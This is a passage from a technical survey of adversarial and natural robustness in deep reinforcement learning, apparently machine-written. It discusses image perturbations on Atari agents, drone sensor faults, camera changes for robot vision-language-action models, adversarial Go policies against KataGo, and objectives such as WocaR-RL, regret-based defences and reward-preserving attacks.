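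where $C$ is the agent's ordinary score, $D$ its score with altered images and $M$ the game's fixed minimum score. An impact of 0 means that the agent lost nothing, and an impact of 1 means that it fell to the minimum. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent that dropped from 21 to 0 would have an impact of 0.5. All the results are averages over 10 runs.

The first experiment compared these changes with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the agent choose a different action. The agents were vanilla double deep Q-networks (DDQN), which estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest estimate. The experiment tested six ordinary changes in each of five games, and in 24 of the 30 comparisons the ordinary change did at least as much harm as the attack. The perspective change did more harm than the attack in all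 five games. It also altered the images less than the attack did, according to a similarity measure designed to match human perception. In JamesBond, the perspective change had an impact of 0.865, compared with 0.451 for the attack, and its perceptual distance from the original images was less than a twentieth of the attack's.

These results do not show that ordinary changes are as harmful as the worst case, because the Carlini-Wagner attack only makes the agent switch actions. It doesn't search for the switch that lowers reward most, and it doesn't plan ahead as a learned adversary does.

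The second experiment added two kinds of adversarially trained agent. SA-DDQN applies Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty to Q-networks. RADIAL computes upper and lower bounds on each action's value under any permitted perturbation of the observation, and penalises overlaps that could make the agent prefer the wrong action. The table gives the impact of each change in two games.

| Change | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | BankHeist: vanilla | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL | Pong: vanilla |
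|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Compression | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.805 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

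Almost every agent collapsed, with an impact of at least 0.95 in 32 of the 36 cases. The four exceptions all involved adversarially trained agents. Under blur in BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost nothing, while the vanilla agent lost 98% of its score. RADIAL did as badly as the vanilla agent, so the two defences do not fail in the same cases.

The table is a poor basis for ranking the agents, because Korkmaz kept the settings from the first experiment, which were already strong enough to ruin vanilla agents' performance in both games. If a change ruins every agent's performance, the results can't show which agents would have withstood a milder one. Korkmaz therefore also varied the strength of four of the changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression. Brightness offsets $\beta$ between 3.1 and 20 had an impact close to 1 on the adversarially trained policy but a negligible impact on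 the vanilla one. Korkmaz reports that vanilla agents were more robust across a wide range of settings, and concludes that standard training gives more robust policies than the best adversarial training. The blur results are an exception.

### Sensitivity to fine and broad patterns

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial training moves an agent's sensitivity from fine patterns in the image to broad ones. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture, while high-frequency waves vary from one pixel to the next. If $F(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$, the energy at frequency $f$ is

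$$E(f)=\sum_{\max(u,v)=f}|F(u,v)|^2.$$

Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel changes only the image's zero-frequency component. Blur and compression mostly remove high frequencies, while the Carlini-Wagner attack adds energy at high frequencies. An agent that learns to resist such attacks may ignore fine patterns and rely more on broad ones, which a change in brightness disturbs.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) provides evidence for this shift. It computed the smallest change that made SA-DDQN and vanilla agents switch actions in three games, then measured the energy of that change at each frequency. The changes that worked on SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those that worked on vanilla agents.

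The explanation fits SA-DDQN's results under blur in BankHeist and the collapse under brightness shifts. It doesn't fit RADIAL, which also trains against small changes to single pixels but lost 98.5% of its score under the same blur. The smallest change that makes an agent switch actions is also an indirect measure, since the new action may earn almost as much reward. A more direct test would add changes of equal size in one frequency band at a time and compare the lost reward.

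In a second test in the 2021 paper, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded the drop in the value of the agent's chosen action. Adversarial training concentrated this sensitivity in fewer pixels. In Pong, the ratio Korkmaz used to measure the spread fell from 49.8 to 1.95. If all the sensitive pixels mattered equally, these figures would correspond to about 2,480 and 4 of the image's 7,056 pixels.

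Korkmaz's later work gives conflicting answers on whether adversarial training changes an agent's weaknesses. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that adversarially trained agents share sensitive directions with vanilla agents, meaning that the same pattern added to the image harms both. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two kinds of agent have separate unstable directions, and that the instability of the robust agents varies much more over time. The 2022 method transfers a direction found in one state to other states and agents, while the 2024 method extracts the main direction from all the states an agent visits. Both papers found that adversarially trained agents still have weaknesses.

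### What the defences promised

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that its guarantee is narrow but that the image tests do not disprove it, because they change pixels by more than it covers. Korkmaz gives SA-DDQN's budget as 1/255, or one grey level per pixel. The brightness settings in the 2023 tests include offsets of 40 and −275, which imply pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, the offsets that ruined the adversarially trained policy were about 3 to 20 times SA-DDQN's budget. Rotating or shifting the picture exceeds the budget by far more at the edges of objects.

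In 2021, Korkmaz did find changes inside the budget, smaller than 1/255, that made SA-DDQN agents switch actions, and concluded that the certified defence could be overcome. However, the smoothness penalty discourages such switches but does not rule them out in every state. A switch also does not necessarily reduce reward by much, so this finding alone doesn't show that the worst-case return is low.

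The reply is weaker against Korkmaz's other criticism, that adversarial training makes agents perform worse outside the budget. A narrow guarantee may not be worth having if it makes ordinary failures more likely. The brightness results suggest this can happen, but SA-DDQN's results under blur show a benefit outside the budget. Two defences and a handful of Atari games are too few to show which outcome is more common.

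The objection applies to the usual choice of errors rather than to worst-case return itself. The set $B(s)$ in the definition can contain any false observations, such as every version of a frame with a brightness offset of up to 20 and a rotation of up to 3 degrees. The adversary would then choose two numbers at each step instead of 7,056 pixel values, which makes the worst case easier to search for. The equation for the strongest adversary holds for this set too. The hard part is knowing which errors belong in the set, which depends on where the agent will work.

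### Sensor faults

Real sensor errors often persist. A miscalibrated sensor may read too high for hours, and a satellite receiver between tall buildings may report a position on the wrong street until it moves away. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) reports that the duration of an error mattered more than its size when an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent observed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed.

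All four training methods that Glossop compared withstood independent random noise. Even a very large error had no effect on any of them if it lasted only two steps. But a much smaller constant offset that began early in the episode made the agents drop the pole. A sawtooth error, which grows steadily and then resets, quickly reduced the reward to zero for every method.

Two of the four methods, RARL and RAP, train the agent against learned adversaries that push on its body. They did no better overall than PPO, which has no adversary, and PPO did best of the four when the observations had a constant offset. Protection against one kind of disturbance did not carry over to another, as the critics would expect. However, an adversary with a large enough budget can choose a constant offset, so a worst-case test could have exposed a weakness that random noise did not.

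A limit on the size of the error does not fit some common faults, such as delay, where the agent receives a correct observation of a state that has already passed. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second, a delay of 33 milliseconds makes its observed position wrong by 66 centimetres, and the error doubles if the drone flies twice as fast. Designers who know the delay can include it in training. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes a drone-racing agent trained with delays of 33 milliseconds for images and 11 for actions, to match the real drone.

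Dropout, in which a reading goes missing, cannot usefully be treated as a small error either. *Learning to Fly* (2026) sets out a test for drones that follow a target by camera. At each step, the camera observation disappears with probability 0.2, and the agent receives no extra training to prepare for it. The same protocol tests noise in observations and actions separately.

For satellite positioning, however, a fixed limit makes good sense. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied delivery drones that avoid each other by changing speed along fixed routes. The drones' shared policy learned by PPO with accurate positions. Signals that bounce off buildings can cause position errors of tens of metres, so the adversary could move each reported coordinate by up to 60 metres and each reported speed by up to 2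 metres per second. A severity $R$ between 0 and 1 scaled these limits:

$$o=(1-R)s+R\xi,\qquad \|\xi-s\|_\infty\le\kappa.$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s$ the true state, $\xi$ the adversary's false state and $\kappa$ the limit for each quantity. The adversary made nearby drones appear farther away and approaching drones appear to be leaving.

Zongo and Wei counted how often two drones came within 100 metres of each other. This happened 0.02 times per episode with accurate positions, 0.19 times at a severity of 0.25 and 0.67 times at a severity of 1. They then tried two safeguards that needed no further training. Both first worked out the most dangerous positions and speeds consistent with the reports, assuming a severity up to a chosen level. One safeguard replaced the policy's action if it failed a hand-written safety rule, but this barely helped. The other showed the policy the dangerous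 state and let it choose its action. With an assumed severity of 0.7, that state placed each drone in a pair up to 42 metres closer to the other along each coordinate than reported. This second safeguard cut the average number of near-collisions across all severities from 0.24 to 0.02.

With accurate positions, though, the second safeguard raised the near-collision rate from 0.02 to 0.08. That is about 8 near-collisions instead of 2 in the 100 episodes at each setting, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The safeguard also relies on correct headings. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that an attacker who could falsify headings might defeat it by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

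This adversary has a limit on each coordinate, like those the critics reject, but the limit reflects errors that receivers actually make. The algorithm's limit is also in metres, which an engineer can interpret directly, unlike a limit in grey levels, which does not match what a person sees in a picture.

Adversarial training may also help against errors of this kind. *ARMOR* (2025) reports tests in which attackers corrupted a drone's GPS receiver, gyroscope, accelerometer or magnetometer. Agents trained with RARL, which brought no overall gain on the cart and pole, succeeded in 78% to 92% of cases, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. Another method, HRP, succeeded in 30% to 62% and crashed in 15% to 60%. The paper's own method did slightly better than RARL, succeeding in 83% to 94%. It uses a history of recent readings, which helps when the attacker increases a GPS error too slowly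 for any single reading to look wrong.

### Camera and lighting changes for robots

Some of the most detailed tests of ordinary image changes concern vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Most learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them that did well on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, by changing one aspect of the scene at a time. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, and its rules forbid training on any of them (*DIVA*, 2026).

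Four of the seven kinds of change affect only what the robot sees: the angle of the main camera, the lighting, the background textures, and image noise such as blur. The others alter the instruction, the robot's starting pose or the position of objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks that five of the models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
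| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 |

The ten models had an average success rate of 91% in unchanged scenes, 61% with altered lighting, 51% with image noise and 28% with a moved camera. π0-fast ranked eighth in unchanged scenes but first when the camera moved.

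RIPT-VLA is the only one of the ten models trained partly by reinforcement learning. Its training starts from OpenVLA-OFT and continues on the tasks, with success as the reward. Its results under altered images were within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column. Reinforcement learning in unchanged scenes therefore did little for robustness here, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

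A second camera helped far more. When the main camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of the tasks with a second camera on the robot's wrist and 16.8% without one. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models that still had the wrist view completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks. The wrist view gives the robot information that the altered main image no longer provides, and smoother responses to the main image could not supply it.

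Some apparent robustness came from ignoring the input. Rewording the instructions did comparatively little harm, but Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on one group of tasks with no instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell nearly to zero, and the robot often went for the original object. This is a practical example of a problem with Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss under attack, which treats a policy that ignores its observations as perfectly robust.

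Newer models have improved on these results, but unevenly. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to what the robot currently sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. It completed 98.3% of tasks with altered lighting, 84.0% with image noise and 69.7% with a moved camera. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) would have looked highly robust if tested with image noise alone, which lowered its success rate by only half a percentage point. Moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%.

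In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported that its model completed 98.2% of tasks in unchanged scenes and 60.9% when the camera was moved. The best competing model scored 14.9 points higher with the moved camera but still failed almost a quarter of the tasks.

Together these tests strongly support one part of the critics' case, because scores in unchanged scenes and under image noise do little to predict performance when a camera moves. They do not support the claim that adversarial training makes agents fragile, because they do not compare models trained with and without it.

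### Go programs that lose with accurate observations

Agents can also have severe weaknesses that involve no false observations. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games. These opponents made only legal moves, and KataGo always received the true board position.

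Amateurs could beat the opponents at Go, but the opponents beat KataGo with a trick called a cyclic attack on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it while KataGo fails to detect the danger. The trick also worked on other Go programs, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

Testing KataGo with sensor errors would not have revealed this weakness, whatever the limit on their size. Ordinary games had not revealed it either, because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and rarely met such positions. Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent to beat KataGo, a method also used to find weaknesses in robot controllers. So the Go case is evidence against using small observation errors as the only test, but it also shows the value of searching for the worst case.

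A search of this kind needs some limit on the adversary, and in Go a distance between observations would be meaningless. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, used computing effort instead. On one of their definitions, a program is robust if training an opponent that beats it takes a large amount of computation. They tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions with cyclic attacks.
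- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds.
- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was the cause.

The table shows the win rates of opponents trained against the defended programs. A program that takes more search steps looks further into the game before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman with 64 steps.

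| Defended program | Opponent's method | Search steps per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo with attack positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
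| KataGo after nine rounds | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | The same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence had stopped the original attack completely, and after nine rounds KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But each program lost to a new opponent trained against it afterwards. The opponent that won 81% of its games against the nine-round program took less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. More search helped the nine-round program, and the same opponent won only 4% of games when the program used 4,096 search steps.

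Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring. A person who understands the trick can defend against all of them about equally well, but the programs seem to have learned each variation separately. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer also classified the successful attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer as cyclic attacks.

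These appear to be the most recent published tests of Go defences. KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). That match did not test whether the cyclic attack still works.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and they suggest that training on enough different attacks might eventually make the program safe. The obstacle is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds of training.

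## The view that the scores should be traded off openly

A designer often has to give up some of one score to gain more of another. Some researchers treat this as an ordinary design decision, like choosing between a faster car and a safer one. On this view, the scores measure different goods, and the designer should state how much of one to give up for the other. The simplest way is to choose a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and look for the policy that maximises

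$$(1-w)\,J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)+w\,J_{\text{worst}}(\pi).$$

For large tasks, training methods replace the second term with something they can measure, and the meaning of the weight depends on the replacement.

### Penalising inconsistent actions

The smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 replaces worst-case return with a measure of how much the policy's behaviour changes under false observations. Training minimises

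$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\,\mathcal R(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual training loss, $\mathcal R$ is the penalty and $\kappa$ is its weight. In the PPO version, described earlier, the penalty grows with the largest shift in the average action that a permitted false observation can cause.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) need a different penalty, because a false observation either changes their chosen action or leaves it alone. A yes-or-no measure gives gradual training nothing to work on. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalise a narrow lead:

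$$\mathcal R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

Here $a^*$ is the network's preferred action in the true state and $c$ is a small positive number. For each state in a batch, the algorithm searches for the permitted observation that most raises another action's value relative to that of $a^*$. Suppose that under this observation the network values $a^*$ at 5.0 and the next-best action at 4.8. If $c$ is 0.5, training widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.5, after which the penalty has no further effect.

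The weight $\kappa$ does not give the rate at which natural return is traded for worst-case return, because the penalty is not measured in reward. Its scale also depends on the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO. For DDPG, which outputs one definite action, they tried values from 0.1 to 3 on two small tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the others. A reader cannot tell from $\kappa=0.03$ alone how much natural return the designer was willing to lose, and can learn this only after training, from the separate scores.

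The penalty also counts every visited state equally, although mistakes do more harm in some states than in others. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe (2026) studied attackers who steer an agent towards behaviour they choose. Yamabe found that a policy's sensitivity to false observations matters most early in an episode, so this version of the penalty gives later steps less weight.

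### Estimating the worst case during training

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two routes home. Both are safe when the agent's observations are accurate, but one passes close to a bomb. Smoothing can keep the agent's mistakes small on either route, yet even a small mistake near the bomb is disastrous. The paper's method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), estimates the return under attack and rewards the agent for choosing the safer route.

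The method adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. For each next state $s'$, it works out which actions a permitted false observation could trigger. It uses convex relaxation, which bounds the network's output over all these observations at once. The resulting set, $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$, contains every such action and perhaps a few others.
2. It trains a second critic, $\underline Q$, on the assumption that the adversary always triggers the worst action in this set. The critic's target is

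$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a').$$

3. It updates the policy to favour actions with a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value.
4. It applies the smoothness penalty, multiplied by the importance of each state, $\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$. In Pong, the importance is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly matters.

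The full loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}}+\kappa_{\text{wst}}L_{\text{wst}}+\kappa_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}},$$

where $L_{\text{wst}}$ falls as the policy's estimated worst-case value rises, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is the weighted smoothness penalty.

Liang and colleagues proved that repeating the second step leads to the exact worst-case value if the set of actions is exact. Convex relaxation can add extra actions to the set, but these can only lower the estimate. Apart from errors in the learned critic, the method therefore never overestimates the worst-case value, whereas the return measured under an attack can overestimate it.

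WocaR-RL trains a second critic on steps the agent has already taken, instead of training an adversary. On three of four simulated robots, it needed half as many training steps as methods that train an adversary alongside the agent. On Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent learned to lower its body, while an agent trained against the PA-AD adversary learned to hop on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect the hopping was a response to that particular attacker.

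The weight $\kappa_{\text{wst}}$ comes closer to an exchange rate, because it compares two values. At 0.8, the final setting on three of the robots, a gain of 10 in worst-case value counts as much as a gain of 8 in ordinary value, if both estimates use the same scale. Liang and colleagues raised the weight gradually. On Atari games, they kept it at 0 for the first 2 million steps and then raised it to 0.5 over the next 4 million, so that the agent could learn to play before it had to be cautious.

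### Regret

Choosing the policy with the highest minimum score, a rule called maximin, may give up a lot of ordinary reward for a slightly better worst case. Decision theorists often use regret instead, which is how much less a choice earned than the best choice would have earned in the same circumstances. In the following invented example, a car chooses between two lanes.

| Lane | Reward, accurate observations | Reward, attack | Lowest reward | Largest regret | Own loss under attack |
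|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 60 |
| Slow | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 5 |

Under maximin, the slow lane is the better choice, since its worst score is 45 and the fast lane's is 40. Minimising the largest regret leads to the fast lane, because it earns 5 less than the best choice under attack, while the slow lane earns 50 less than the best choice when there is no attack.

Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, use the word differently. Their regret compares a policy with itself, as in the last column:

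$$\delta^{\pi,\nu}=V^{\pi}-V^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $V^\pi$ is the policy's value with accurate observations and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ its value under adversary $\nu$. By this measure the slow lane wins, because it loses only 5 under attack. The measure can even prefer a choice that is worse in every case. If the fast lane earned 100 without an attack and 50 with one, and the slow lane earned 45 either way, the slow lane would have no regret at all. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss under attack has the same weakness.

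One of the methods in the paper deals with this by putting ordinary value back into the objective. It maximises $V^\pi-\beta\delta$, where $\beta$ is a "caution weight". With the exact regret, this equals

$$(1-\beta)V^{\pi}+\beta V^{\pi,\nu},$$

so the method is a weighted sum after all. In the table's example, the fast lane wins unless $\beta$ is above about 0.91. A weight above 1 would make no sense, because the agent would then gain by earning less when nobody attacks.

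The exact regret is too hard to minimise, because it depends on every possible adversary and does not break down into one-step problems. Belaire and colleagues approximate it with a running total:

$$\delta(z)=R(z,\pi(z))-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,\pi(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\delta(z')].$$

Here $z$ is the observation, $N(z)$ is the set of true states that could have produced it, and $z'$ is the next observation. At each step the agent compares the reward its action would earn if the observation were correct with the lowest reward that action could earn in any state in $N(z)$. The total can miss an attack that doesn't lower the immediate reward but leads the agent to a worse state, because the total is calculated along the path the agent would take if the observation were correct.

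Belaire and colleagues built three methods on this total. RAD-DRN works like a Q-network, but it predicts future regret instead of reward and picks the action with the lowest prediction. A second network then learns, over 500 episodes, when to choose between that action and the one with the highest ordinary value. RAD-PPO adjusts a policy by gradient steps to reduce the total. RAD-CHT trains agents and adversaries in levels. Both sides start by acting at random, and at each later level they respond to a mixture of opponents from the levels below.

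The table gives average scores on a simulated highway, where the car earns reward for staying in the fast lane without crashing. The learned adversary slightly shifts the reported position of a nearby vehicle. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful false observation in several small steps. CARRL is a maximin method that chooses the action with the highest worst-case value.

| Method | Accurate observations | Learned adversary | PGD |
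|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla DQN | 24.9 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| CARRL | 24.4 | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| RADIAL | 28.6 | 2.4 | 15.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 21.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RAD-DRN | 24.9 | 22.7 | 18.8 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| RAD-CHT | 21.8 | 21.1 | 21.5 |

The regret methods kept at least three-quarters of their scores under both attacks. RADIAL did best with accurate observations and worst against the learned adversary. CARRL kept a good ordinary score but was not robust, so the usual complaint that maximin methods are too cautious does not fit this result.

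A second test on the same highway shows why it matters to measure reward as well as changes in behaviour. The attacker struck only at chosen moments, six to eight times in the example Belaire and colleagues report. Only 5% of the attacks on RADIAL changed its action, but its score fell from about 22 to 4.2. Attacks on RAD-CHT changed its action 60% of the time, yet it still scored 20.1. RADIAL had learned to resist being misled, while RAD-CHT apparently drove so that its mistakes did little harm, for example by leaving more room around other cars.

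The evidence from other tasks is weaker. On HalfCheetah, RAD-PPO scored 4426 with accurate observations and 4240 under a maximal action difference (MAD) attack, compared with 4724 and 4008 for RADIAL. But Belaire and colleagues tested the simulated robots only with MAD and PGD attacks, and a learned adversary might reduce RAD-PPO's score to well below 4240.

Regret is also a poor guide when most actions earn the same immediate reward. In Pong, where points are rare, RAD-DRN scored 14 under attack. RAD-PPO scored at least 20, which Belaire and colleagues credit to PPO itself.

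In a later paper, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Probabilistic Perspectives on Error Minimization in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the lowest reward with an average. The agent forms a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each true state that could lie behind the observation. Their "adversarial counterfactual error" is the policy's value without an attack minus its value when it must act on this belief. They approximate it with a similar running total:

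$$\delta(z,b)=R(z,\pi)-R(b,\pi)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\delta(z',b')].$$

Suppose an action earns 10 if the observation is right, but the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the observation is wrong and the action will earn −100. The earlier method records a loss of 110, while the new one records 11, the difference between 10 and the expected reward of −1. The agent is therefore less cautious about unlikely dangers, and the result depends more on how good its beliefs are. It forms these beliefs by considering how an adversary might have produced the observation, assuming that useful attacks change the agent's action a lot. For simplicity, it uses only the current observation.

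The PPO version has three main steps. It estimates the future reward and the future error along each recorded path, subtracts $\lambda$ times the error from the usual measure of how good an action was, and updates the policy with the result. Belaire and colleagues proved that the running total differs from the true error by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K\Xi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K$ is the highest value of any state and $\Xi$ limits how far an attack can change the probabilities of what the agent observes next. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limit exceeds $K$ itself unless $\Xi$ is below about 1%. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on its tests, in which Belaire and colleagues report that it beat earlier defences on highway driving, Atari games and simulated robots.

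### Keeping part of the reward attainable

A strong attacker can make training useless. If an agent cannot see anything while it crosses a narrow bridge, it cannot learn to cross, however much it practises. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the attacker according to how much reward the agent can still earn under attack, so attacks are weaker on the bridge and stronger on open ground.

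Let $N(a)$ be the most the agent can earn after action $a$ when there is no attack, and $W(a)$ the most it can earn under the strongest attack within the perturbation budget. A permitted attack must leave a value of at least

$$W(a)+\alpha\,[N(a)-W(a)]=(1-\alpha)W(a)+\alpha N(a).$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, the share of the gap that must stay attainable. At $\alpha=0$ the attacker has its full strength, and at $\alpha=1$ it can do no harm.

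This limit implies an approximate rule for when the agent should choose a safer action. Suppose action $a$ is better than $a'$ without an attack, and the attacker reduces both to the lowest value allowed. The agent switches to $a'$ when

$$(1-\alpha)W(a')+\alpha N(a')>(1-\alpha)W(a)+\alpha N(a).$$

Moving the worst-case values to one side and dividing by $1-\alpha$ gives

$$W(a')-W(a)>\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,[N(a)-N(a')].$$

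The gain in the worst case must exceed $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary conditions. At $\alpha=0.3$ the factor is about 0.43, so losing 10 points in ordinary conditions requires a worst-case gain of more than about 4.3 points. At $\alpha=0.6$ the same loss requires a gain of more than 15 points.

For example, crossing a bridge might earn 100 points without an attack and 20 with one, while a detour might earn 90 and 30. The detour earns 10 points less without an attack and 10 more in the worst case. An agent with $\alpha=0.3$ would take the detour, and one with $\alpha=0.6$ would cross the bridge.

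The rule is approximate because the strongest permitted attack may leave more than the minimum, and the excess may differ between the two actions. Schott and colleagues show that this correction vanishes as the attacker's budget shrinks. They also found that if the attacker can destroy all reward everywhere, the worst-case values of all actions are equal, so the agent keeps its ordinary preferences however small $\alpha$ is, as long as it is above 0. A very large budget can therefore make an agent less willing to take a detour.

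Their experiments with neural networks cover only attacks on observations. They began with a HalfCheetah agent trained for 20 million steps by soft actor-critic, and trained it for 30 million more under attack:

1. An attack algorithm uses the agent's critic to find the direction in which a false observation would do most harm.
2. A separate network predicts the agent's return for attacks of different sizes. The algorithm picks the largest of 40 sizes that leaves the required share of the reward. Since nobody knows the best possible policy, it uses a slowly updated copy of the agent to estimate what is attainable.
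3. It draws the actual size at random, with a 99% chance of staying below the chosen one. The remaining attacks are harder.
4. It updates the agent and the prediction network, and starts again.

Agents trained with $\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.7 did well at all the attack sizes tested, and 0.6 gave the best results. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training with sizes drawn uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ scored higher both with and without attacks. In some additional tests, agents trained for one attack size slightly outscored the $\alpha=0.6$ agent at that size.

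These results come from one task and three training runs per setting, and none of the attacks was a learned adversary. Schott and colleagues limited the combined error across all 17 numbers the agent observes, and tested limits of up to 0.2. The usual HalfCheetah budget allows an error of 0.15 in each number, or about 0.62 combined. The numbers may be on different scales in the two set-ups, which is another reason not to compare the scores directly.

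The only evidence on attacks on dynamics, which change where an action leads, comes from a small grid world with known rules. The agent had to reach a goal in one corner while avoiding cells that end the game with a penalty. An agent that planned for the full worst case became so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal. An agent with $\alpha=0.3$ reached the goal while still allowing for some interference. Schott and colleagues leave tests of such attacks on neural-network agents to future work.

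### Priorities and sets of policies

A designer who finds it hard to choose a weight can set an order of priorities instead. The agent first maximises natural return, and then becomes as robust as it can without losing more than a stated amount. This is a lexicographic objective, named after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before it looks at the second. With a tolerance of $\tau$ points, the problem is

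$$\max_\pi \text{robustness}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)\ge \max_{\pi'}J_{\text{nat}}(\pi')-\tau.$$

Consider four invented policies:

| Policy | Natural return | Worst-case return |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 90 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 70 |
| D | 85 | 40 |

If the second objective is worst-case return, a tolerance of 0 selects A, a tolerance of 10 selects B, and a tolerance of 40 selects C. The tolerance is easier to interpret than $\kappa$ because it is in points of return. But it limits losses only on the first objective. With a tolerance of 9, the designer has to accept A, even though one more point of tolerance would raise the worst-case return from 20 to 50.

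Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues apply this idea to false observations in *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2024). Their second objective is for the policy to act similarly on true and noisy observations, so it addresses random errors more directly than errors chosen by an adversary.

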